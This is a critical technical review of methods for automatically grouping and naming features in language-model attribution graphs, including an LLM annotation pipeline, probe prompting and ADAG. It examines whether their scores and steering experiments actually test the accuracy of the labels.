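Feature detection stays between 81% and 83% as the pipeline goes from 50 features to 200, then jumps by 11 points to 93.4% when it sorts the whole graph. This is probably because the wrong options become easier to rule out. A human who groups 34 features in a graph of several hundred leaves out many near-duplicates, and the judge loses a point whenever it picks one of those. Once the pipeline has sorted everything, the only ungrouped features are those whose descriptions fit no group. Text detection barely rises in the same step.

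To check for bias in the judge, Patel and colleagues repeated the tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The large gap on feature detection remained, so it can't be explained by GPT-5 mini scoring its own groupings higher. Feature detection still matches descriptions with descriptions, though, whichever model is the judge. On text detection, the human groups scored slightly higher than the full pipeline, 81.9% to 81.3% with Gemini and 72.0% to 70.9% with Claude, but differences this small mean little with 15 graphs.

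Neither test can detect a wrong group name, because both use the condensed description instead of the name. An annotator who had called the "Texas" group "legal documents" would get the same score as one who had called it "Texas", and the same is true of the names that GPT-5 mini chose. The scores also reflect little of the third pass, which does most of the renaming and discarding. It removes about 43 features and three groups from the average graph, and feature detection rises from 92.3% to 93.4%.

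The pipeline looks somewhat better in the side-by-side examples than in the scores. On a French prompt about the season after spring, it produced a "say summer" group, while the human annotators had a vaguer group for seasons and times of year. On the French version of the Michael Jordan prompt, it found a "say football" group that competes with the right answer. These names are more informative than the human ones if they are accurate, but a reader would have to check the features in each group to find out.

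### Finding the state between the city and the capital

The pipeline's best result comes from prompts with a known intermediate step. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, 50 with a US state as that step and 50 with a country. The pipeline produced a group for the intermediate step in 97 of them. They examined the other three by hand and found that the pipeline had missed the relevant features in two and that the third graph had none.

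These graphs are easy to group. Heavy pruning left an average of about 45 features in each, so the first pass usually covered everything. GPT-5 mini also received the prompt and Gemma's likely answers, and it can link Dallas to Texas without the graph, so it could have labeled any loosely related set of features "Texas".

There is some evidence that GPT-5 mini used the feature descriptions and did not just infer groups from the prompt. In the one graph without features for the intermediate step, it did not create a group for that step. Patel and colleagues also reran the pipeline on Gemma's individual neurons, using code from Arora and colleagues, whose method groups neurons by their measured connections and not by their labels. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Burlington, the transcoder graph had a "Vermont" group but the neuron graph didn't, although GPT-5 mini could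 have worked out Vermont from the prompt just as easily. Across all 100 prompts, it grouped only 21.6% of the neurons, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. So it does leave things out when the descriptions don't support a group. A tougher test would be to give it the Dallas prompt with descriptions from an unrelated graph and see whether it still creates a "Texas" group.

To get the count of 97, a program searched the group names for the state or country, and the researchers corrected its mistakes by hand, such as a failure to match "Portuguese" with "Portugal". Names that begin with "say" also count as matches, so a group called "say Texas" would count even if its features only detect Texas in the question. The result shows that the pipeline can find features on the right subject. Patel and colleagues rely on steering experiments for evidence that those features affect the answer.

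### Addition

Addition is a harder test because one can't guess the mechanism from the question and the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had found two parallel routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one that computes the last digit exactly and one that estimates the size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 sums with two- and three-digit numbers, then had a language model sort the names of the 1,885 resulting groups.

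| What the name describes | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on the surface of the prompt | 1,228 | 65% |
| Saying a number | 542 | 29% |
| An arithmetic mechanism | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

The groups for 114 + 405 and 60 + 90 have names like "plus sign", "digit tokens", "year digits" and "digits and currency". None of the names describes carrying, estimating or looking up a result. One group is called "plus as 'at least'", presumably for the sense in "50+", and was apparently not merged despite the rule about merging other senses.

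Yet on 20 of these graphs the groups scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. The feature detection score is 20 points higher than the experts' groups scored on the reference graphs, although the prompts differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Patel and colleagues rightly conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure. For example, a group of features that all respond to the digit 4 is coherent but shows nothing about how the model adds.

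*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports something similar for individual features. Features from randomised models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while those from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. In many settings, the usual scores didn't reflect this difference.

The reason the pipeline missed the mechanism is less certain. Ameisen and colleagues found in their addition study that descriptions written from example texts are a poor guide to arithmetic features. But the test also assumes that Gemma's graphs contain the structure found in Claude. In both published examples, Gemma only has to produce the first digit of the answer, such as the 5 in 519, which depends little on the exact last digit. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues describe evidence from other researchers that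 models represent numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometry. They note that attribution graphs of the same task show lookup tables instead, possibly because transcoders break up the geometry. If so, even a perfect grouping would recover only the transcoder's version of the mechanism.

### Screening a thousand graphs

Because this pipeline takes few resources to run, researchers can study prompts that nobody chose on the basis of a prior suspicion. Patel and colleagues collected 1,000 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, where Gemma's most probable next word was the true one but had a probability of at most 0.8. (Their workshop abstract gives the number of sentences as 200.) They annotated all 1,000 graphs automatically. A larger model, GPT-5.4, then scored each graph from 1 to 10 on five qualities, including hidden intermediate steps, competing answers and unexpected mechanisms. The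 researchers used the scores to select ten graphs for manual review and judged two interesting.

The first graph has the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continues with "Fork". The graph has several groups about rivers, although the prompt doesn't mention water. When the researchers let Gemma continue, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River", so they suggest that it was planning ahead. It may have been, but "North Fork" is a typical river name, and the features could be active simply because they help produce "Fork". The second prompt is about a film that won "the Academy Award for Best", which Gemma continues with "Animated". The graph has separate groups for animation, documentaries and movies, which suggests that the model represents several possible award categories at once.

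Finding two interesting graphs out of ten is a decent result for a few minutes' reading per graph. But the researchers reviewed only those ten, so nobody knows how many of the other 990 were interesting.

Wrong labels can also mislead the screening. GPT-5.4 receives the prompt, the answer, the groups and some sample descriptions, but not the edges, even though one of the five scores is for whether the groups form a genuine chain. Its scores therefore depend largely on the groups' names, and a wrong name can easily make an ordinary mechanism look unexpected. The false account of "3 + 5 =", in which the model recalls the answer from something like a reference, would probably score very well.

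Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 graphs in 1,000 contain a surprising mechanism and another 50 only look surprising because of a wrong name. If the judge flags both kinds at the same rate, five of every six graphs it flags will be mistakes. The rule against isolated curiosities should remove some of these mistakes, but it will also remove some of the real surprises.

### Hypotheses, and what the pipeline leaves out

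Patel and colleagues defend their approach by saying that they treat circuit tracing as a tool for generating hypotheses. They asked for the simplest annotation that gives some insight into a graph, and leave confirmation to later work. For example, attribution graphs suggested that Claude plans its rhymes, and other researchers then studied such planning in separate papers.

The defence is partly right. A wrong group does little harm if somebody tests it before believing it, and at 5 cents a graph, many wrong groups are affordable. But a diagram with a false name looks as finished as one with a true name, and the person reading it may not run the test. Later testing also doesn't help with groups the pipeline discards, such as a grammatical group that GPT-5 mini dissolved, because they never become hypotheses.

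The researchers acknowledge that they studied only one model, with mostly one set of transcoders, on a narrow range of tasks, and that GPT-5 mini was the only annotator they tried. They call the grouping naive because it ignores each feature's layer and position and the edges between features, and because it doesn't work backward from the output as human annotators tend to.

Position is probably the easiest of these to add, because the graph file already records it for every node and including it would add only a few words to each line of the list. The human annotators of the Dallas graph treated one feature differently at two tokens. GPT-5 mini can't do this without positions, because both nodes have the same description.

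## Can features be grouped by what they do instead of by their labels?

Giving GPT-5 mini each node's position would fix only part of the problem, because it would still have to rely on descriptions it couldn't check. Two other methods start from measurements. Probe prompting records where each feature becomes active on a few related prompts. ADAG calculates which words in a prompt contribute to a unit's activation and which answers the unit makes more or less likely. Both methods can group features without stored labels, but the groups still have to be named, and the names are often less reliable than the measurements behind them.

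### How probe prompting sorts features

Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, introduced the method in November 2025, and Birardi and Paulo reworked it for the June 2026 version, which has six steps:

1. Take the graph for one prompt and keep the features that together carry 95% of the influence.
2. Have a language model write four or five short prompts, called probes, about the concepts that the graph should contain.
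3. Run the model on each probe and record every feature's activation on every token.
4. Summarise each feature's behaviour across the probes, including where it peaks and how widely it is active.
5. Apply fixed thresholds to this summary to give the feature one of four roles.
6. Name the feature after a word at or near its peak, then merge features that have the same role and name.

For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Wilmington, the probes include "The capital city of Delaware is Dover" and "A state in the United States is Delaware". They stay close to the original sentence pattern but change which words fill each position. A feature that responds to "Delaware" will activate wherever that word appears, while a feature that helps to produce the answer should still activate on the "is" before the answer.

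The thresholds rely on a list of 87 function words, such as "is", "the" and "of". All other words count as content words.

| Order | Role | Typical behaviour on the probes | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dictionary | Peaks on one particular word | The same peak in at least 80% of probes, and no other peak |
| 2 | Say X | Peaks on a function word shortly before a content word | A strong, consistent preference for function words; layer 7 or later |
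| 3 | Relationship | Is active across much of the sentence | The median of (peak − mean) / peak is below 0.45 |
| 4 | Concept | Peaks on several related content words | Layer 3 or earlier, or no strong preference for function words |

The method gives each feature the first role whose conditions it meets. It leaves out features that fit no role and features whose role or name holds on fewer than 60% of the probes.

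### From "is" to "say capital"

Feature 74108 in layer 20 of the public Gemma-2-2B CLT shows what the probes add. It is active on "is", the last word of the Dallas prompt, so an annotator who saw only that prompt could take it for a detector of the word "is".

Across the probes, the feature keeps peaking on "is" while the rest of the sentence changes. It responds most strongly, with an activation of 63.31, to the "is" before "capital", whereas a simple "is" detector should respond about equally to every "is". Because the feature peaks on a function word in a late layer, the thresholds classify it as a "say X" feature. To find X, the program searches up to seven tokens forward from "is", skips function words such as "the" and stops at "capital", which gives the name "Say (capital)".

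(Read literally, the first rule in the table would classify a feature that always peaks on "is" as a dictionary feature for "is". The software presumably applies that rule only to content words.)

This is better evidence than a single prompt can give, but as with Neuronpedia's "say 8" label, the name comes from the word that follows in the text, not from a measured effect on the output. The name "say (capital)" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the feature promotes the word "capital" or the names of capital cities, and only the second would help produce "Austin" on the Dallas prompt.

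### The probes limit the names

The language model that writes the probes receives a list of concepts the researchers expect to find in the graph, such as the places in the question and the answer. The names then come from words in the prompt and the probes. Someone who expects a war's dates to involve numbers and years would get groups about numbers and years. Goodfire's odd-and-even feature would fall into one of these groups or into none, unless someone had thought to write probes that contrast odd and even years.

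A name can be too narrow even when its subject is right. One of Birardi and Paulo's examples of the concept role is a layer 4 feature that they call "Hopper", after the painter Edward Hopper. Its activation reaches about 21 on his surname, but it also reaches 10.1 on "paintings" and 7.5 on "painter" in a probe that mentions neither Hopper nor his work, so the feature may well represent painting in general. The probes can't distinguish the two possibilities because Hopper is the only painter in them, but adding one about Monet would help.

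The same thing seems to happen on a larger scale between the Dallas graph and a graph for Oakland, where the answer is "Sacramento". Of the features the two graphs share, 119 are in the same group in both and 29 change groups. Fifteen of those 29 are in "Say (Austin)" in the Dallas graph and "Say (Sacramento)" in the Oakland graph, and another 4 change from "Texas" to "California".

Birardi and Paulo count these changes as appropriate because each name fits its own prompt, but I think the changes suggest that the names are too specific. A feature that is active in both graphs is probably not specific to Austin, and more likely promotes capital cities or answers to questions about places. If so, the name "Say (Austin)" makes it look as though the model has already determined its answer, when it may have determined only the kind of answer.

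A name from probes can still improve on a stored label. On Neuronpedia, feature 12928 in layer 1 of the same CLT has the automated label "AssemblyCulture". An early version of probe prompting called it "(Texas) related", which fits the feature's top activating text, a Texas government document. This name may also be too narrow, because the feature's activations for "Dallas" and "state" were only about 10% lower than for "Texas", but it is more useful to an annotator than the stored label. The disagreement between the two names is also useful because it marks a node that an annotator should open.

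### The automated Dallas grouping

For the Dallas prompt, probe prompting sorted 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight supernodes. The resulting graph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the human-annotated graph.

The automated version covers more of the computation, but it also uses about twenty times as many features, which generally raises both scores. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the eight groups make sense.

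The groups are also hard to check. They contain 57 features on average, and looking through every feature in all the groups would take nearly four hours at 30 seconds each. The pipeline takes 14 to 24 minutes per prompt on one GPU. Readers of the finished diagram will probably have to trust the names even more than readers of a human-annotated graph, who can open every feature in the diagram in about ten minutes.

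Over 82 prompts about US states, books, products and paintings, the method's mean completeness was 0.89 and its mean replacement was 0.69, so Dallas is not one of its better cases by these measures.

Neither version shows whether probe prompting groups features better than the alternatives do. In the November version, Birardi compares it with clustering features by the similarity of their activations. Features in the same probe-prompting group are more likely to peak on the same token, with a consistency of 0.425 against 0.183 for clustering. But probe prompting uses those peaks to form its groups, so it should score higher on this measure. In the June version, Birardi and Paulo compare their groups with random sets of features, with features chosen by influence and, for the Dallas prompt, with the human-annotated groups. They list the lack of a comparison with another automated grouping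 method as a limitation.

### Do the thresholds matter?

Birardi and Paulo tuned the thresholds by hand on a few graphs and then fixed them for the main experiments. They list the lack of a formal sensitivity test as a limitation, but an appendix reports a simple one. Moving each of the four main thresholds by 10% changed the roles of 0.05% to 1.5% of about 8,000 features, so the exact values don't seem to matter much.

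The choice of four roles is harder to defend. When Birardi and Paulo used clustering algorithms to find natural divisions in the same measurements, one produced 8 clusters, another 10 and a third 13. When they set an algorithm to produce exactly four, its clusters agreed only moderately with the rules, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Birardi and Paulo conclude that the roles are a coarse version of a finer structure.

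The dictionary role is the weakest of the four because it also includes early-layer features that aren't stable enough to pass the first rule. One is a layer 3 feature named "Island", which Birardi and Paulo describe as behaving like a Rhode Island detector. Its highest activation in their example, 11.5, is on the word "is" in a probe that doesn't mention Rhode Island. The rules don't allow "say X" features before layer 7, so the program had to assign it another role.

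Another test is whether a feature that appears in two graphs on the same subject gets compatible groups in both. Only 7.3% of shared features got unrelated groups for US states, compared with 39.7% for books. Birardi and Paulo suggest that their program had trouble matching literary names such as "Anna Karenina". If so, the features may be more consistent than the books figure indicates, but an annotator would still see the inconsistent groups.

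The word list restricts the method to English. When Birardi and Paulo tried a French prompt about the opposite of "petit", the program didn't classify "est" and "de" as function words, and the "say X" rule either never applied or applied in the wrong places. Adding French function words fixed this. Birardi and Paulo also acknowledge that they tested only one model with one CLT, that every prompt in the main experiments requires two-step factual recall, and that the graphs leave out how the model determines which tokens to attend to.

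### ADAG: measuring what goes in and what comes out

ADAG, from Arora and colleagues, takes a set of prompts of one type, such as questions about the capital of the state containing a given city. For each prompt, it gives each unit two lists of numbers. The units are individual MLP neurons, as in their locality experiment. ADAG doesn't need a list of function words or specially written probes.

Let $m$ be the neuron's activation, $x_i$ the vector for the $i$-th token of the prompt, and $\ell_j$ the logit of candidate answer $j$. The neuron's *input attribution* to token $i$ and its *output contribution* to answer $j$ are

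$$\text{Attr}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{Contrib}_j = m\,\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial m}$$

The derivatives are gradients, which describe how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly. Input attribution therefore estimates how much of the neuron's activation came from each word. Output contribution estimates how much the neuron added to, or took away from, each of the model's five most likely answers. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 2, and each unit of activation raises the logit of "Austin" by 0.3 and lowers that of "Oklahoma" by 0.1, its contributions are 0.6 and −0.2. (These numbers are invented.)

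These profiles include indirect effects through later layers, unlike Neuronpedia's list of promoted outputs. Their signs distinguish neurons that promote an answer from those that suppress it. Arora and colleagues freeze the model's nonlinear parts at their values on the prompt, so the profiles, like attribution graphs, don't show why the model attended to a particular word.

### Turning the profiles into groups

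Two neurons should share a group only if they respond to the same words and have the same effects. For each prompt, ADAG computes the cosine similarity $a$ of their input attributions and the cosine similarity $b$ of their output contributions, and replaces negative values with 0. It then combines them with a harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

The harmonic mean $s$ is low unless both similarities are fairly high. Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", so that $a = 0.9$, but promote different answers, so that $b = 0.1$. The ordinary average of $a$ and $b$ is 0.5, but $s$ is 0.18. $s$ is 0 if both similarities are 0, or if one neuron promotes the answers that the other suppresses.

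ADAG averages $s$ over all the prompts where both neurons appear, which gives a matrix $S$ of similarities between every pair. It then uses *spectral clustering*, which treats the neurons as a network and looks for places where the links between them are weak. With $D$ as a diagonal matrix of each neuron's total similarity to the others, it computes

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2}$$

and takes the eigenvectors of $L$ with the $k$ smallest eigenvalues. These give every neuron $k$ coordinates that place closely linked neurons near each other, and a standard algorithm, k-means, then divides them into $k$ groups.

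When the procedure sorted neurons into 64 groups on the capitals questions, almost no pair in the same group had entirely opposite effects on the answers, compared with 10.3% of pairs when k-means was applied directly to the combined lists. However, the groups are not very distinct. Their silhouette score was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean more compact and better separated groups.

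Arora and colleagues chose $k$ by hand, using 64 groups for the capitals questions, 20 for a set of prompts about medical advice and 256 for addition. A small $k$ can merge different roles and a large one can split a single role into several groups, but they give no rule for finding a value in between.

Their results for the Dallas question list 25 of the 64 groups, including ones labeled "Iowa Cedar Rapids" and "Hawaii Hilo". They note that many such groups are weak and hardly affect the output. An annotator working by hand would probably leave them out.

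### Writing and scoring the descriptions

Once the features are grouped, language models describe each group. An *explainer* model receives the group's averaged input attributions, shown as prompts with the most important words highlighted, and describes what activates the group. Claude Haiku 4.5 describes the group's output contributions, which it receives as scores from −10 to 10.

A *simulator* model then tries to predict the true scores from only the description and the prompts. ADAG rates the description by the correlation between the predicted and true scores, where 1 is perfect. It generates several descriptions for each group and keeps the one with the highest correlation.

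Arora and colleagues compared machine and human descriptions of eight groups that researchers had made by hand for the Dallas question. One expert wrote descriptions from the same evidence the explainer used, and the simulators scored both sets.

| Hand-made group | Inputs: machine | Inputs: human | Outputs: machine | Outputs: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.941 | 0.784 | 0.946 | 0.610 |
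| Texas | 0.871 | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.951 |
| state | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.810 | 0.477 |
| capital | 0.928 | 0.907 | 0.828 | 0.792 |
| location | 0.771 | 0.618 | 0.739 | 0.579 |
| say Austin | 0.437 | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| say a location | 0.465 | 0.545 | 0.846 | 0.656 |
| say a capital | 0.797 | 0.853 | 0.727 | 0.518 |
| Mean | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.648 |

Arora and colleagues conclude that the machine describes inputs about as well as a person and outputs much better. But the machine made 20 attempts at each description and kept the one that scored best on this same test, while the expert's descriptions were not selected this way. The researchers report elsewhere that going from 5 attempts to 20 raises input scores substantially. A fairer test would choose the machine's best description on some prompts and score it on others.

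Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the output descriptions and simulated the scores, so the large lead on outputs may also come from the model finding its own wording easier to interpret than the expert's. With one expert and eight groups from a single question, the comparison can't separate these effects from real skill.

The expert did better on inputs for all three "say" groups, most clearly for "say Austin" (0.665 against 0.437). Such groups can respond to many different words that lead to the same answer, so the highlighted words may not show clearly what they have in common. An annotator is most likely to need help with these groups because they are closest to the answer.

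### The final label has no score

After the scoring, Claude Opus 4.6 condenses each group's two descriptions into a label of one to three words. This label appears in the diagram, but the simulators never test it.

The labels are not stable. Arora and colleagues call group 0 "western state capitals" in one table and "Montana capitals" in another. They call group 8 "not[factual city answers]" in one and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in the other. The "not" marks a group that suppresses something. If these are the same neurons, as the numbering implies, the labels changed from a general role to a single state even though the measurements did not change. Someone who saw only "not[Phoenix Arizona]" on a diagram of the Dallas question would probably dismiss the group as irrelevant.

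Some of the descriptions behind the labels are poor too. One input description begins with the meaningless string "mustacheardownloader", and another gives "hard drinks" as an example of a location. A description can predict the scores well enough to be chosen and still make little sense to a reader.

The instructions for the labelling step also include an example in which a group that responds mainly to "Dallas" gets the label "Texas". The Dallas question is a weak test of the labels because this example gives Claude something close to the expected answer.

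Addition is a better test of the grouping. Arora and colleagues ran ADAG on 10,000 sums of two-digit numbers in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and plotted each group's activity over all of them. For 18 + 24, they found one group that is active when the sum is even and another active when it is near 40 or 140. The names of GPT-5 mini's groups for addition in Gemma almost never described a mechanism. The two results aren't directly comparable, because they come from different models and ADAG used thousands of sums, while GPT-5 mini was given one graph at a time. But they suggest that measured effects can reveal structure that descriptions based on example texts miss.

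The group labels again omit some of this structure. The group that is active near both 40 and 140 is labelled "sums near 42", which leaves out half of its behaviour, and two different groups share the label "correct diverse addition". A reader could correct the first label by looking at the group's plot, but most tasks have too many possible inputs to plot them all.

Arora and colleagues say they have yet to study what determines attention's targets for these neurons. ADAG needs many prompts of the same type, while a Neuronpedia graph covers only one prompt, so an annotator would have to write the others. Arora and colleagues say the pipeline should work with any tracing method, but they have not shown that it works on the transcoder features that people group on Neuronpedia.

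## Do steering experiments catch a wrong label?

A steering experiment changes how active some features are and records the effect on the output. It can catch a wrong label only if that label predicts a result that a competing label doesn't. Most published experiments on groups of features test whether the group affects the answer at all, which is an easier test.

### Testing a group and testing its name

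Suppose an annotator sets a group called "Texas" to zero on the Dallas prompt, and the probability of "Austin" falls. The group evidently contributes to the answer. But "Austin" would also fall if the right name were "Dallas", "say Austin" or "US geography", so the result is not evidence for "Texas" over those names.

If $E$ is the result, $N$ the name and $R$ a rival name, the result favours the name by a factor of

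$$\frac{P(E \mid N)}{P(E \mid R)}$$

If a fall in "Austin" is 95% likely under both names, the factor is 1 and the experiment can't help anyone choose between them. Now suppose the annotator replaces the "Texas" features with "California" features from another graph, and the model answers "Sacramento". If that answer has a probability of 0.6 under the name "Texas" and 0.02 under "US geography", it favours "Texas" by 30 to 1. (These numbers are invented.)

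Even this swap can't distinguish the labels "Texas" and "say Austin", because replacing "say Austin" with "say Sacramento" would also produce "Sacramento". A prompt asking for the abbreviation of the state containing Dallas could distinguish them, because amplifying a "Texas" group should favour "TX", while amplifying a "say Austin" group should favour "Austin".

### Steering on hosted graphs, and Anthropic's tests

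Neuronpedia lets users steer features from a graph in the browser. They pick nodes, set a new strength for them, and compare the model's continuations with and without the change. Lin's California example from August 2025 was one such experiment. A feature's name doesn't affect the steering, so a wrong name stays on the node unless the user notices that the result doesn't fit it.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic designed their perturbation tests to check the graph itself. They suppress or amplify a whole supernode in the original model, not the replacement model, and check whether supernodes further along the graph and the output change as expected from the arrows. To keep the supernode's features from influencing each other, they hold activity fixed over a chosen range of layers and look for effects in later layers. They often have to push features well beyond their normal range to get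 a clear effect, probably because the transcoder captures only part of the mechanism.

These tests are good evidence for the arrows. If suppressing one group weakens another, however, it does so whatever the two groups are called.

Lindsey and colleagues came closer to testing a label in their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt with features for other places, including California, China and the Byzantine Empire, and the model answered with the matching capital. Hardly any rival account of the "Texas" features would predict the answer "Constantinople".

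### Swapping 49 states for Texas

Birardi and Paulo ran similar swaps on a large scale with the groups from probe prompting. For example, one prompt might be about a city in Indiana, with the answer "Indianapolis". Their program suppresses the groups named after the city, state and capital in that prompt's graph and amplifies the corresponding groups from the Dallas graph. If the names are right, the model should now answer "Austin".

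By default, the program adds −2 times the usual contribution of each suppressed feature and 20 times that of each amplified one. The graphs hold the model's attention patterns fixed, but these patterns can change during steering, so a successful steering experiment doesn't depend on that simplification.

Of their graphs, only the one for Dallas had a published human annotation, so they used it as the target and each of the other 49 states as a source.

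| Features amplified | Swaps that produced "Austin" | Features per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Automated groups | 40 of 49 | 96.5 |
| Human groups | 38 of 49 | 4.0 |
| 10 most influential | 3 of 49 | 10 |
| 21 most influential | 3 of 49 | 21 |
| 100 most influential | 6 of 49 | 100 |
| 200 most influential | 1 of 49 | 200 |
| Human groups, names shuffled | 0 of 49 | 3.4 |

The last row is the most relevant to labels. The paper's main text calls it a random control, but the appendix describes it as the human annotators' own features with the group names shuffled. The program uses those names to decide which features to amplify, so it amplified the wrong ones and every swap failed.

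A swap can therefore expose a gross naming error that would not affect the completeness and replacement scores, but it is a crude test. The shuffled names also led the program to features with less than a third of the influence, which may explain some of the failures. A milder mistake, such as "Texas" for a group that represents Texan cities, could have led the program to the same features as the correct name.

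The human and automated groups did about equally well, but the automated groups needed about 24 times as many features. A success with 96 features is weak evidence about any one of them, because dozens could be in the wrong group as long as enough of the others promote "Austin". The comparison also covers only the amplified features, because the suppressed features came from the automated groups in every row.

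The influential features did badly partly because they had fewer chances. For the named groups, the program tried seven combinations of city, state and capital groups, and a state counted as a success if any combination worked. Features without names can't be divided this way, so they got only one combination. When each combination is counted separately, 30.1% worked for the automated groups and 26.2% for the human ones, compared with 12.2% for the best set of influential features.

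In an earlier version of the experiment, the influential features kept their automated names and the program tried the same combinations. The top 200 features then succeeded for 82% of states, as often as the automated groups. Birardi and Paulo rejected that version as unfair because it used the labels it was supposed to exclude. Its result also doesn't separate the effect of the names from the effect of the extra attempts.

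### Where the 72.8% comes from

Using every state as both source and target gives 2,450 pairs. Birardi and Paulo report a 72.8% success rate across these pairs, but that rate uses the best result from many attempts at each pair.

| Setting | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| City, state and capital groups, default strength | 31.4% |
| State and capital groups only, default strength | 43.6% |
| Best of the seven combinations for each pair | 69.8% |
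| The same, with a search over strengths | 72.8% |

Including the city groups makes the swaps succeed less often. Birardi and Paulo think this is because those features represent the model's input rather than the output it should produce. The drop is larger for questions about who wrote a book, where the success rate is 66.7% with the book and author groups but 5.6% when the program also swaps the groups for the character named in the question.

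The program tries seven steering multipliers between 0.1 and 20 and stops at the first success. If none works, it finds the interval where the model's output changes fastest and tries six more values inside it. The multipliers that worked cluster around 2.4 and 6.9. None of 80 near misses succeeded when the multiplier was raised to 50, 100 or 200.

Such a search is a reasonable way to find out whether a group can redirect the model. It is a lenient test of the group's name, because one success in many attempts counts as support for the name. A fair comparison has to give other features a similar number of attempts.

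Birardi and Paulo use two controls. For the first, they draw random features from outside all the groups related to the question, matching the number of features in each layer. They try three such sets per pair, with the same search over strengths, and keep the best result. For the second, they take features in descending order of influence until the total matches that of the named groups.

| Domain | Named groups | Random features | Influential features |
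|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

Three random sets are still fewer than seven combinations, but that difference can't explain gaps of 34 to 78 points in the first three domains. For US states at the default strength, the paper reports two different success rates for random features, 4.6% in one table and 0.2% in another. Both are far below the 31.4% for named groups.

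The result for paintings, where the model has to give the painter's first name, is much weaker. The test of the influential features ran on only 56 of the 90 pairs, and their difference from the named groups on those pairs could be due to chance (p = 0.23). At least one success is also doubtful. Birardi and Paulo call a swap to Monet's *Water Lilies* a hit "in name only", because "Claude" reached a probability of only about 6% and stayed behind "Georges", the original painter's name.

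### Removing an answer is easy

A swap has to remove the old answer and produce the new one. Random features were good at removing the old answer.

| Domain | Old answer suppressed: named groups | Old answer suppressed: random features |
|---|---|---|
| US states | 92.8% | 83.4% |
| Books | 64.4% | 88.1% |
| Products | 64.4% | 87.4% |
| Paintings | 37.8% | 74.4% |

These figures are for the default setting. In three of the four domains, random features suppressed the old answer more often than the named groups did, but they almost never produced the right new one. Birardi and Paulo explain that almost any large disturbance can remove an answer, while producing a particular answer requires features that carry information about it.

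This is a problem for the simplest steering experiment, in which an annotator switches off a group of features and the answer disappears. Without a comparison with random features, that result is weak evidence even that the group is special. But the figures probably overstate the problem for small groups, because the random swaps involved many features and amplified some of them by 20, which disturbs the model far more than setting five features to zero.

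### Failures that suggest a better name

Some failed swaps help check the labels because the model gave a specific wrong answer. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, it named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. Birardi and Paulo infer that the features in the "Kansas" group represent Kansas cities.

In another swap, the question was about the founder of the company that makes Windows, and the target was Oculus, the headset maker founded by Palmer Luckey. Amplifying the company groups should have produced "Palmer". Instead the model gave "Rift", the name of the headset, a probability of about 55%. Birardi and Paulo suggest that their "company" groups in this domain really represent products.

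In each case, one name predicted the wrong answer and another fits the answer the model gave. But the researchers thought of the better names after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that such explanations are only hypotheses. "Kansas cities" would need a new test, such as a prompt that asks for the state's abbreviation. If the name is right, the group should still promote city names.

### Intermediate steps

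Patel and colleagues steered the groups that GPT-5 mini had made for the intermediate step in questions about capitals, such as "Texas" in the Dallas prompt. Setting these groups to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it, whether or not Gemma had answered the prompt correctly.

This supports the claim that the groups matter. The increase on prompts that Gemma had got wrong is the more persuasive result, because a general disturbance would be unlikely to produce it. The experiment is still a weak test of the names. The researchers selected the groups by name, then measured the probability of the correct capital, so a group named "Texas" could pass even if it really represented Dallas or promoted "Austin" directly.

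Arora and colleagues' results are more useful for checking names because they report the model's five most likely answers after zeroing each ADAG group. On the Dallas question, zeroing the group "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%, with "Oklahoma" at 22.1% and "Atlanta" at 11.8%. The model still answered with places in the southern US, but the probability was spread across more states, which fits the group's name.

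Zeroing the "capital city first token" group gave a more decisive result, making "Texas" the top answer at 93.4%. If the group had represented Texas, zeroing it should have made "Texas" less likely along with "Austin". The model seems to have kept the state but lost the instruction to name its capital.

Arora and colleagues conclude that the labels are accurate, but their results for a question with the answer "Atlanta" make this less certain. Steering several of the groups has little effect, leaving "Georgia" at about 63% and "Atlanta" at about 34%, so the unsteered probabilities, which they don't give, are probably close to these.

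| Group set to zero | "Georgia" | "Atlanta" |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with little effect | about 63% | about 34% |
| "Georgia Savannah" | 75.8% | 5.5% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | 72.3% | 26.6% |

Someone relying on the label "Georgia Savannah" would expect that removing the feature would make the model less likely to answer "Georgia", but it made that answer more likely. Removing "not[southern capitals]" should make "Atlanta" more likely, as it slightly did for "Austin" on the Dallas question, but "Atlanta" became less likely.

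Neither name is necessarily false. Probabilities sum to 1, so an answer can become less likely just because a competitor gained more. The longer description of the second group also mentions southern state names, which the short name leaves out. Removing a group that suppresses both "Georgia" and "Atlanta" could easily boost "Georgia" more.

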